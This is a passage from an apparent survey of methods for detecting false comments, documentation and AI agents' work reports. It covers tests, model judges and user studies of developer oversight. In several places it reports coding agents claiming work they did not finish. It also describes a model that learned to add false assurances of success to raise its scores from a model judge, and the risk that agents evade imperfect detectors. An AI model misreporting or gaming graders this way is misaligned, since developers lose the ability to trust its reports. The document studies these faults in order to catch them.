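Tests based on accurate comments passed more often than tests based on inaccurate ones, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). It was clearer for comments that misdescribed the code's behaviour, and the remaining analysis left out comments with other kinds of error. In that analysis, an accurate comment scored higher than an inaccurate one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for StarCoder's comments was 63%.

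That is better than the result from the similarity scores, but it makes a poor filter. One cut-off removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If 30 of 100 comments were inaccurate, it would reject about 14 inaccurate comments and 20 accurate ones. The share of inaccurate comments would fall only from 30% to 24%. A developer could more sensibly use the score to decide which comments to check first.

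### Filtering out bad tests

Some tests failed for reasons unrelated to the comment. For one correct comment, most of the tests failed because of an attempt to read a data file that did not exist. Another failed test called a deprecated method, one that developers plan to remove later. The model wrote the test as if the call would have no effect, though nothing in the comment suggested this. The method still worked, so the test failed.

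*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) uses a second program to remove such tests. If a test based on the documentation fails on the real code, a model writes a new version of the method from the same documentation. CASCADE reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the real code but passes on the new version, and no test does the reverse.

For example, the documentation of a widely used Java method, `startsWithAny`, wrongly described it as case-insensitive. A test that requires "HELLO World!" to start with "hell" fails on the real method but passes on one written from the documentation. A badly written test would probably fail on both, so CASCADE would ignore it.

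The researchers tried the method on 71 descriptions that developers had later corrected, along with the 71 corrected versions.

| Method | False descriptions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 41 | 27 |
| Tests and a second program | 15 | 2 |

The second program removed nearly all the false alarms but also almost two thirds of the correct detections. In both remaining false alarms, the new code and the tests shared a wrong assumption about something the documentation did not specify.

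When half the descriptions were false, 88% of CASCADE's reports were correct. This fell to 39% when only one description in ten was false, because many more true descriptions could trigger a false alarm. Results on current projects were similar. In the nine projects that Kiecker and colleagues list, CASCADE, using mostly an older model, made 30 correct reports and 44 false ones. The researchers passed 13 of the more serious mismatches on to maintainers, and developers have since fixed 10.

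In some of these cases the error was in the code. Bogus, a tool that generates random test data, is supposed to produce numbers anywhere in a chosen range, but it crashed when the range started at a very high value.

### Where the tests come from

Tests that record a program's current output as correct preserve its faults. Lee, An and Yoo (2025), in *METAMON*, give the example of a method that should extract "line" from "line.separator" but returns "ine", so the generated test expects "ine".

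Recorded behaviour is still useful if it is checked against something other than the code. METAMON uses a language model to check whether each recorded result fits the documentation. On 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation, half with artificial faults, it found 48% of the mismatches, and 72% of the mismatches it reported were real.

Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, applies a similar idea to pull requests. His tool runs the same tests before and after a change, then asks a model whether any difference in behaviour fits the description. One pull request to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, was meant to support more kinds of array but also unintentionally changed the result of an entropy calculation from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The method can therefore detect changes that a description leaves out. When the model classed a difference as unintended, it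 was right 58% of the time, and it caught 60% of the unintended differences.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how much the specification contributes to tests, using small Python tasks with short requests that left out awkward cases. Given the full specification as a paragraph, a model wrote tests that caught 27 of 30 faulty programs. Without it, a model that first planned which cases to cover wrote tests that caught only two. In the main comparison, tests based on the short request also rejected 33% of correct programs, while those based on the specification rejected none.

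The researchers chose tasks with hidden requirements, which favours testers who know the requirements. On algorithmic problems with clear instructions, having the specification made no difference. The large gap therefore applies mainly to rules that a tester could not easily guess, and those are also the rules a user most needs described accurately.

### One model for the code, the text and the tests

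Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied how well models' tests detect faults in their own code. They collected faulty programs written by five models, favouring those with faults that were hard to expose. Tests that a model wrote in the same session as the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new session from the task description alone.

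Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the difference. Showing the model the task description as well as the code helped very little, and asking it to reason step by step did not solve the problem. These experiments measured faults in code, but a false description could go undetected in the same way.

A model that had written both the constructed browser game and its README might test the line "Compete with players worldwide in real time" by checking that the table has thirteen names and that a high score moves the player up. It might also write a test with a mock server that sends a rival's score. All three tests would pass, and the README, the tests and the work report would agree, but none of them would be evidence that a second person can play.

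A fresh session given only the README is more likely to produce a test with two players. The session can use the same model, since Konstantinou and colleagues improved detection without changing models. But if the README itself is ambiguous, the model may misread it the same way each time. And if the README accurately describes a fault, tests based on it will pass.

### The game on two devices

To test the multiplayer claim, a tester opens the game on a laptop on home Wi-Fi and on a phone on mobile data. Two tabs in one browser would not be a fair test, because they can share the score table stored on that device.

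The tester plays on the laptop as "Tester A" and gets a score high enough to enter the table. They watch the table on the phone for five minutes, reload the game and look again, then repeat the test by playing on the phone and watching on the laptop. On the laptop, the browser's network panel lists what the game sends and receives.

"Tester A" appears on the laptop but never on the phone. Both devices started with the same twelve rivals and the same scores. The network panel shows the game's files arriving at the start and nothing after that. When the tester turns off the laptop's connection and plays another round, the table still updates.

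| Observation | What it refutes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The table lists twelve other names | Nothing | All four claims, since the names could be real or invented |
| The laptop's score never appears on the phone | These two players competed in one live ranking | Whether the server was down, updates are slow, or each region has its own table |
| The laptop sends and receives nothing during play | This round included live competition with anyone, near or far | Whether scores upload later, or another mode is online |
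| The table updates without a connection | The table needs other people's results to work | Whether the game uses a server when it has a connection |

Together, these results show that the tested mode has no live competition, but the game could still have an online mode hidden in a menu. In a small game, the tester can largely rule that out by opening every menu.

Other results would have been less clear. If the score had appeared on the phone only after a reload, the game would have had a shared score table, but perhaps not one most people would call "real time". If the laptop had sent data after each round, the data could have been usage statistics. Even a successful live match between two devices in one room would not show that the game works worldwide. Repeating the test with a game known to work online can help show whether the tester's own network is blocking the connection.

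Agents can do this kind of test, but one agent on one device is not enough, as *Breaking Single-Tester Limits* (2025) points out for chat and multiplayer games. In *Agent for User*, Feng (2025) gave each virtual device its own agent to test TikTok features such as live streaming and voice calls. The agents covered 75% of 24 tasks that needed several users, and the system helped find 26 faults. Task coverage doesn't show how many faults the agents missed.

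### Examples and general properties

Some documentation contains examples that a computer can run, a feature the programming language Rust has built-in support for. If a function's documentation includes an example showing that the median of 3, 1 and 2 is 2, a tool can run it whenever someone changes the code and report an error if the answer differs. This can reveal that the example is out of date, but not that a sentence beside it about empty lists is false. The documentation of `startsWithAny` also had usage examples, but running them could have exposed the error only if one of them mixed capital and small letters.

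A property-based test covers more cases. The tester writes a general statement about the program's behavior, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that drops repeated numbers. The test checks that the output is in order and has the same contents as the input, so a random list with a repeated number exposes the fault.

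The inputs still have to include the right cases. If one input in 1,000 triggers a fault, the probability that 200 independent random inputs will find it is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

A tester who reads the documentation carefully can raise this by generating more inputs near the limits it mentions.

Jing and colleagues placed 365 faults in 40 Python libraries and gave agents the documentation as the only standard of correctness. When told to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the faults. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, later reached 88% on the same faults with Claude Opus 5. These rates are much higher than CASCADE's, but Jing and colleagues included only faults that property-based tests can expose. They left out problems that depend on networks, databases or what appears on the screen, so the rates are weak evidence of how well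 such tests would check a README's claim of online play.

Accuracy is also lower outside such benchmarks. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an earlier agent that inferred what to test from the code and its documentation. Jing and colleagues report that 56% of that agent's bug reports were valid when people checked them.

Shukla and colleagues also compared properties from two sources on 25 applications that coding agents had built. One agent wrote properties from the product requirements before opening the code, while the other received only the code. Together they found 169 candidate faults. Both agents found 70 of these, the agent with the requirements found another 56, and the code-only agent found another 43. The faults found only by the agent with the requirements more often concerned what the product was supposed to do, such as incorrect calculations or lost updates,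 while those found only by the code-only agent more often concerned malformed or extreme inputs.

Tests based on code are useful, but less suited to finding promised features that are missing. This comparison used a language model to classify candidate faults, and people checked only 25 of them.

### Agents that use the finished program

Some agents test an application by operating it in a browser, as a user would. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports that its testing agent never passed any of ten broken applications but raised five false alarms in 20 checks of working ones. Larger tests under harder conditions found many more misses.

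*WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 web applications built by an AI service. Agents received the original request, wrote their own checklist and tried each item. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed 95 faults in 20 applications and gave agents only the running program, with no description of what it should do.

| Test | What the agent had | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
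| WebTestBench, ten models | The original request | 14.6% to 33.3% |
| WebTestBench, GPT-5.1 only | The request and a checklist written by people | 63.4% |
| GUITAR-Bench, seven agents | Only the running application | 6.3% to 72.6% |

The checklist raised GPT-5.1's result from 33.3% to 63.4%. This suggests that a large part of the detection work is splitting a description into definite claims, as with the README of the constructed game. GUITAR-Bench used newer models and different faults, so its higher top score doesn't show that agents do better without a description.

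The best agent on GUITAR-Bench, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, reached the relevant part of the screen for 94.7% of the faults but reported only 72.6%. Sometimes it didn't take the action that would trigger the fault, or it saw the result but didn't recognise it as wrong. Weaker agents made similar mistakes. One converted 421 to Roman numerals, got CDXX (420), and noted that the converter "works normally". Another saw a window stay open after creating an item and assumed this was meant to let users create several.

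An agent with an accurate description might have recognised the second fault. But a false description could also mislead it, for example into taking a table of invented names as confirmation of online play. The best agent found only half of the faults whose effects appeared on a different screen from the action that caused them. Effects on another person's device are probably even harder to detect. Kong and colleagues left out games and complex real-time systems with several users because they considered them beyond current agents.

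### Existence, absence and intent

Tests are better at refuting some claims than others. "The app can export notes as a PDF" is a claim that something exists, while "the app saves every change" is a claim about all cases:

∃ action a: a produces a PDF

∀ change c: the app saves c

A single exported PDF proves the first claim, but no number of failed attempts strictly refutes it, because the tester may have missed the right menu. One lost change refutes the second claim, but even a thousand saved changes don't prove it. A formal proof could cover every case, but only if someone has written the claim in logic.

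False claims that a feature exists, or phantom features, are hard to refute by testing alone, but more precise text makes it easier. A tester who has notes to export can refute "Press E to export your notes as a PDF" on the first try if nothing happens, while "Powerful export options" gives the tester much less to try.

Claims that software does not do something often cover all cases too. Suppose an app's privacy page states that the app never sends notes to anyone. One captured upload of a note would refute this, but a week without one would not prove it, since the app might send notes only after a crash or when the user signs in.

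Claims about intent may be impossible to test. A function described in a comment as a temporary workaround will behave the same way whether or not its author planned to replace it.

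## Trials of detection by comparing the text with code and logs

Running a program to check its description can require a second device, a working server or hours of a tester's time. It is easier to have a tool or a language model compare the description with the code, or with the record of an agent's work, and flag whatever doesn't match. This comparison can also check claims that running the program would not settle, such as which commands an agent used. Before proposing document testing, Kang and colleagues tried nine checks of this kind on comments written by GPT-3.5, and none worked.

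### Nine checks that failed

Researchers had designed four of the nine checks specifically to find comments that don't match their code. Two of these, Deep-JIT and DocChecker, are trained models. The other two use GPT-3.5 to judge whether the comment and the code agree, one with a direct question and the other with an instruction to reason step by step. Another four checks were similarity scores: BLEU and SentenceBERT compared the generated comment with the human one, while CodeT5 and CodeBERT compared it with the code. The last check, CID, came from question answering, where it is used to detect inaccurate answers by language models.

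Kang and colleagues tested whether each check gave different scores to accurate and inaccurate comments, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the check were useless, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The nine p-values ranged from 0.168, for GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step, to 0.747, for CID.

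A sample of 141 comments could miss a weak relationship. But if about a third of the comments were inaccurate, the sample would give about an 80% chance of detecting a relationship strong enough for the check to rank an accurate comment above an inaccurate one 64% of the time. A weaker check would be of little use to a developer.

All nine checks gave a single verdict or score for the whole comment. Later methods break the job into smaller questions.

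### Tracing names to the code

Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, check a summary one name at a time.

1. A parser, which is a program that analyses the structure of code, lists the classes, functions and variables in a piece of Java.
2. A language model lists the names in the summary, and a filter discards any that the model made up.
3. Text matching looks for each of these names in the code. If a name has no match, the sentences containing it count as unsupported.
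4. For each name that has a match, the model reads the sentences about it alongside the code and labels the description correct, incorrect or irrelevant.
5. If at least one description is wrong, the whole summary counts as hallucinated.

In one example, a method called `getJobID` takes the name of a job and always returns −1. A model from IBM's Granite family wrote that the method connects to a database, retrieves the job's ID and stores a "jobStatus" in a variable. The model apparently based this description on the method's name. The code contains no `jobStatus`, so step 3 can detect that error. The job ID does have a counterpart in the code, so only step 4 can detect the false claim that the ID comes from a database.

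Java experts labelled 411 summaries by seven models and found a false description in 130 of them. Maharaj and colleagues report macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for identifying hallucinated summaries and for identifying sound ones. ETF scored 0.73 using GPT-4o, compared with 0.28 for asking GPT-4o directly.

The direct request probably scored so low because GPT-4o flagged problems in almost every summary. On this collection, a checker would score about 0.41 by labeling every summary as sound and about 0.24 by labeling every summary as hallucinated. The improvement was smaller with Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 0.42 to 0.64.

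ETF can miss a name when the summary writes it differently, such as "prepared statement" for `PreparedStatement`. It also works only on text that uses names from the code, so it would have nothing to trace in the README line "Compete with players worldwide in real time".

### Separating conflicts from omissions

A model asked to find mismatches tends to report harmless omissions as errors. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular open-source projects. With standard prompts, Llama 3.1 flagged at least 90% of the functions in each of four programming languages, and GPT-4.1 flagged between 82% and 91%.

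The tool DocPrism distinguishes three kinds of mismatch between documentation and code. An "over-promise" is documented behaviour that the code lacks, much like a small phantom feature. In pandas, a Python library for data analysis, one function was documented as recording each successful use of another library, but it only set a switch and emptied a list. A "direct mismatch" is a contradiction, such as when the documentation gives the return value as the highest position plus one but the code returns the highest position. An "under-promise" is a detail of the code that the documentation omits.

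DocPrism gives the model a form to fill in. The model summarises the documentation and the code, then answers a yes-or-no question about each kind of mismatch, quoting the relevant lines and explaining any problem. An ordinary script then deletes everything the model wrote about omissions.

The researchers compared this with simpler instructions on 52 Python functions. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages, which imply that six of the functions had a real conflict.

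| Instructions to Llama 3.1 | Functions flagged | Real conflicts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Find mismatches, but don't report omissions | 51 | 6 |
| Label each mismatch by kind; a script removes omissions | 25 | 5 |
| Fill in DocPrism's form; a script removes omissions | 7 | 5 |

The paper gives DocPrism's recall as 0.71, but the tool's accuracy and F1 score are consistent only with a recall of five out of six, or 0.83. Telling the model to ignore omissions had almost no effect. Letting it report omissions separately and then discarding those reports worked much better.

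On the full set, DocPrism flagged 337 functions, and people confirmed a conflict in 211 of them (63%). Nobody labelled the functions it did not flag, so its recall on this set is unknown. At least 11% of the functions therefore had faulty documentation or code, even though developers had written the documentation and the projects were well maintained.

About half of the false alarms came from faulty reasoning by the model and about a third from code it wasn't given. In one case, the documentation said that a function prints information about bugs. The function printed the result of another function, `info()`, and the model flagged the documentation because it couldn't determine what `info()` returned.

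### Detectors trained on artificial mismatches

Many detectors were trained on a collection of Java code and comments that Panthaplackel and colleagues, the developers of Deep-JIT, assembled from the histories of software projects. Each example pairs an old comment with the next version of the code. The pair counts as a mismatch if the programmers changed both the comment and the code, and as a match if they changed only the code.

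Some pairs of code and comment are wrongly labelled as mismatches because programmers sometimes reword a comment that was still true, and others are wrongly labelled as matches because programmers often leave an outdated comment alone. People who checked a sample found that 26% to 28% of the mismatch labels and 8% to 12% of the match labels were wrong. The code and comment in each pair labelled as a mismatch also never appeared together in a real project.

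Xu and colleagues tested C4RLLaMA, the leading detector trained on this collection. On a hand-checked sample from the collection, its precision was 0.83, slightly better than DocPrism's 0.78. On 500 Java functions with their actual documentation, C4RLLaMA flagged every one, and its precision in a sample fell to 0.08, while DocPrism's was 0.58. Deep-JIT may have failed on GPT-3.5's comments for a similar reason, since those comments were also unlike its training examples.

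### Scoring one sentence at a time

ReFEree, the tool by Bae and colleagues, looks up definitions like that of `info()`. It maps which functions, classes and variables in a project depend on which others, and retrieves the ones directly connected to the code in the summary. It then splits the summary into sentences. A model checks each sentence for four faults: a wrong name, a wrong type of value, a wrong account of what the code does, and content unrelated to the code. The score is the share of checks that the summary passes:

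score = checks passed / (4 × number of sentences)

One summary said that a function returns a list of the parts of a web address, when it returns the complete address as text. That sentence fails two checks, one on type and one on behaviour. If it were the only fault in a five-sentence summary, the summary would pass 18 of 20 checks and score 0.90, although Kang and colleagues would label it inaccurate. The failed checks are more useful to a developer than the score because they show which sentence to distrust.

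The table compares ReFEree with G-Eval, an earlier method in which a model gives the whole summary one score. Each figure is the average of three measures of correlation with human ratings.

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval with related definitions | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree without related definitions | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree | 0.459 | 0.480 |

For Python, neither the definitions nor the separate checks helped much alone, but together they did. For Java, most of the gain came from the definitions. All these correlations are still modest.

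The test data also favour ReFEree. Bae and colleagues told ChatGPT to put at least one false sentence into every summary, following error patterns they had seen in ordinary model-written summaries. ReFEree's four checks look for the same patterns. Since every summary was supposed to contain an error, the test gives little evidence of how ReFEree handles entirely true summaries.

### Checking work reports against transcripts

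Code doesn't show whether an agent ran a test or which version it deployed, so a checker needs the transcript to verify such claims. Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in over a third of real work reports, built FaithDetector to find these claims automatically. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report and the transcript up to the report, but nothing later, such as a user's complaint. It compares each checkable claim with the transcript and returns a verdict, the evidence and a reason. Error patterns from the researchers' earlier analysis guide its checks, such as whether a test result belongs to the version that the report describes.

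As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They compared both methods with human labels for 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Found, of 100 unfaithful claims | 87 | 60 |
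| False alarms raised in the process | 9 | 16 |

The last two rows convert the percentages into counts. FaithDetector's precision is 90.9%, so 87 correct alarms imply about 96 alarms in total (87/0.909), of which about nine are false.

As with CASCADE, a larger share of FaithDetector's alarms would be false if unfaithful claims were rarer. About one claim in five was unfaithful in this collection. If only one in 20 were, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 43 false alarms for every 87 correct ones, so about a third of its alarms would be false.

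In one case, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the plain request turned up no clear problem in that part of the report. Someone skimming the code could easily miss the error too, because the list does keep growing.

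The comparison doesn't show that knowledge of the error patterns caused the difference in results, because FaithDetector also had to work through the claims in a set format, while the plain request let the model mention a few problems and stop.

### Why another model judge failed

FaithDetector's results differ sharply from those of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, whose model judge agreed with human coding on only 55 of 99 claims. Of the other 44, the judge accepted 37 that the human coding rejected and rejected seven that the human coding accepted.

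| | FaithDetector | Plain request to GPT-6 Astra | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the claims people rejected | 87% | 60% | 41% |
| Flagged, of the claims people accepted | 2% | 4% | 19% |
| Macro-F1 | 93% | 80% | 56% |

Some of the gap probably comes from the model, since the failed judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The claims were also harder, because the judge received only those that simple matching rules couldn't settle. The researchers then chose the 99 claims to cover the judge's different verdicts, so the sample isn't random even among the hard claims.

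FaithDetector could read the earlier conversation and the tool records, whereas Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe giving their judge a list of candidate actions, such as file edits and commands. Such a list can show that an agent ran the tests, but not whether they passed. About a third of all claims in their study concerned outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", and a single action may not be enough evidence for a claim of this kind.

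The human labels also differ between the two studies. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich required a yes or no for every claim. In an earlier round that allowed "partial", 77% of the answers were "partial", so people must have found many of the claims hard to judge too. Yang and colleagues left out claims that the records could not settle, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Neither study reports how often two people labelling these claims independently would agree, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement was due to errors by the judge.

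An experiment with customer-support agents separates two of these factors, the evidence and the instructions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs of a scripted agent and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Many faults did not change the final reply to the customer. The table shows how often one model flagged the faulty runs, minus how often it flagged the correct originals. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model could not tell them apart.

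| What the model saw | What it had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement came from the evidence, and the rest came from the instruction. The model that saw only the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault. This would have looked like detection if the rate at which it flagged correct runs had not been subtracted.

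Even with every step available, the model often missed false statements in the reply itself. Mohammadi added an invented promise to 50 replies, and the model that had to check each step missed 41 of them. The model was fairly small, with 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better. Still, the result suggests that a judge of work reports should start from the sentences in the report and look for evidence for each, as FaithDetector does.

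### Missing evidence and different rules

In everyday use, FaithDetector would also have to handle claims about servers, databases or other people's devices that the transcript can neither confirm nor refute. A good detector should label these claims unverifiable, but the test didn't include any.

Evaluators can collect more evidence than a transcript provides. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by agents, gives its judge the code before and after the work, the exact changes, the record of commands, and the results of hidden tests that the agent never saw. Hidden tests can settle some claims about the program's behaviour that a transcript leaves open, but a developer who has just received a new program seldom has such tests.

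Comparing a description with code can also fail when the behaviour depends on something outside the visible lines. Kiecker and colleagues argue that a checker that never runs the code would miss the error in the documentation of `startsWithAny`, which wrongly describes the method as ignoring capitalisation. If a method calls another method to compare letters, its own lines may not show whether capitals matter, but a single test can.

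A detector's results also depend on the rule used to label the examples it is developed or tested on. One session's report included the claim that the command `npm install` had created the file `package-lock.json`. The file had not existed before, and the command had succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, and the flag was counted as a false alarm. It would have been counted as correct under a rule that required direct confirmation.

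Wang and colleagues used a more lenient rule in their audit of coding agents' reports on newly built software. They counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it. Yang and colleagues' rule also covers claims that go beyond the evidence, such as the agent's guess about the cause of the silent audio. If FaithDetector flags such a guess and no record contradicts it, the alarm is correct under Yang's rule but false under Wang's. Before adopting a detector, a team should therefore check the detector's verdicts on some of its own reports.

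Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained with an imperfect detector might learn to evade it instead of reporting accurately. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated software environments learned to add assurances of success to its predicted tool outputs. The assurances raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate.

An agent could also avoid every alarm by claiming almost nothing. In one SWE-chat session, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a button on a chart, it had only prepared the code. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but hide the work the agent had done. Yang and colleagues propose testing detectors and graders on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. A grader that penalises only false claims would score the overcautious report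 as highly as the accurate one.

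## Surveys and user studies of how developers check and correct descriptions

Tests and detectors help only if developers use them and act on the results. Many developers say in surveys that they check what AI tools produce, but in interviews and experiments, some developers relied on a comment, a plan or the agent's own summary instead.

### Trust in surveys

*Developer Survey 2026* (2026), run by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, asked how much people trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work. The question received 14,304 answers.

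| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that the share of developers who trust AI rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, counting all four answers that express some trust. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% of developers in 2025 distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. But the 2025 and 2026 surveys offered different answers, so a developer who distrusts AI and therefore checks everything could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify it" in 2026 without changing their mind.

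We also learn little about descriptions from the most popular answer. Verifying that a game connects players worldwide is much harder than verifying that a button exists.

### Checking in surveys

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. To review it, 63% compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines, and 38% relied on automated tests.

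Comparing output with requirements can reveal a missing feature, but not a false claim about something nobody asked for. This comparison also fails if the agent has altered the requirements. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had to make sure that the agent "doesn't make up criteria or change criteria as it goes".

Of Wu's respondents, 41% said agents often claimed to have finished work when parts were missing or broken. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, although a claim such as "I ran the tests" is hard to check without a log. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the volume of code, and half sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

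The respondents described their own habits, and they may have meant different things by "carefully". They were volunteers, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and automated ones, so the percentages are a rough guide to developers in general.

### A false comment in an experiment

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, watched 17 people, mostly students, choose among programs written by AI. In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and, if several pairs tied, return the one that came first alphabetically. Participants had ten minutes and five suggestions, none of them correct.

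Eight participants used an editor that continuously displayed the program's values as it ran. The other nine had to run the code themselves and add print commands to see any values. One of these nine, P15, chose a suggestion that opened with a comment describing alphabetical tie-breaking, which the code did not do. P15 gave "reading the comments on what it was doing" as a key reason for the choice.

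P15 ran the program, but only on the supplied text, where the most common pair was hard to spot by eye. Running the other suggestions would have produced different answers and perhaps made P15 doubt the program. Two more people in the same group accepted programs with the same fault, one without running anything.

Nobody with the live display made this mistake, and five of the eight noticed the tie in the displayed counts. But the groups were small. If three such mistakes fell at random among 17 people, the probability that all three would land in the group of nine is

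C(9, 3) / C(17, 3) = 84/680 ≈ 0.12

The published p-value of 0.206 also includes the probability that all three would be in the other group. The experiment shows that a false comment can lead someone to accept a faulty program, but it is weak evidence that a live display prevents this.

In another task, three people without the live display ran out of time before they finished checking. One of them, P15, had printed results from every suggestion and then lost track of which ones "looked decent". Ferdowsi and colleagues attribute both the misplaced trust and the unfinished checks to the effort of inspecting a running program.

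### Plans and summaries as substitutes for checking

Professional developers also save effort when checking an agent's work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Most of them rarely watched an agent work and instead reviewed the result afterwards, often with shortcuts.

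Some developers treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and the final result and did not care what happened in between. Relying on the plan this way is risky if reports tend to follow the plan even when the work departs from it, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data weakly suggest. The plan and the report could then agree and both be wrong about the program.

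Another developer skimmed the agent's summary and was satisfied if the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". A third asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. A diagram can make a change easier to understand, but the agent could get the diagram wrong too. This developer also gave two different agents the same prompt and trusted their answers more when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

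Developers also deferred to agents on unfamiliar subjects. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit", but a newcomer to a language may not recognise a line that is wrong.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can check everything, but spot checks are most useful for the claims that would do the most damage if false. The interviews can't show how common each shortcut is. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks.

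### A clearer display that raised confidence

If checking takes too much effort, a better presentation of the agent's work might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using a web-browsing agent in three studies of 12 people each. The agent did not write software, but its users faced a similar problem. In the first study, the agent reported in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.

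In the final study, each person judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong. They judged four using an ordinary display of the agent's steps and four using a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence. With the new display, accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, while average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale.

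The published averages make it possible to work out how many judgements of each kind people made.

| Judgement | Ordinary display: number | Confidence | New display: number | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |

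People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display improved accuracy slightly, but only because people rejected fewer right answers. With the ordinary display, they were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so asking how sure they were would have given a useful warning. That difference disappeared with the new display.

The rise in confidence about wrong answers may have come from the new display's green check marks, which appeared beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the record was false. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident". With so few participants, the true rise could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. People who correctly found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, instead of 271.

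### Correcting a false claim

Correcting a claim takes several steps after someone first doubts it. In the real sessions that Yang and colleagues traced, correction took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user. None of these studies tested a complete correction procedure, but the comment about ties shows why each step matters.

The developer first has to find the doubtful claim. The comment may correctly say that the program counts pairs of letters, and also say that the program returns the alphabetically first pair when there is a tie. The developer needs to check the second claim.

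Next, the developer needs an input that would expose the error. In the constructed text "taag", the pairs "ta", "aa" and "ag" each appear once, and the correct answer is "aa". A program that keeps the first of the tied pairs returns "ta", and one that keeps the last returns "ag". This input therefore exposes either fault, while a text with a single most frequent pair would expose neither. Recording the input and the program version lets someone else repeat the test.

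The developer then has to decide whether the text or the program is wrong. Here the task required alphabetical order, so the program is wrong. Without a written requirement, the developer would have to ask whoever wanted the program. The solution may even be to build something nobody had planned, as Soundslice did.

A correction should change only what the evidence contradicts. Yang and colleagues argue that it should preserve any real progress. In their case of the missing database tables, "The new code is in place, but the tables are still missing" would correct the report without hiding the work.

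After a repair, the developer should rerun "taag" and the earlier tests. Two of Dhanorkar's interviewees said that each fix by an agent required another review, and the researchers explain that an agent may change several places at once, sometimes unnecessarily.

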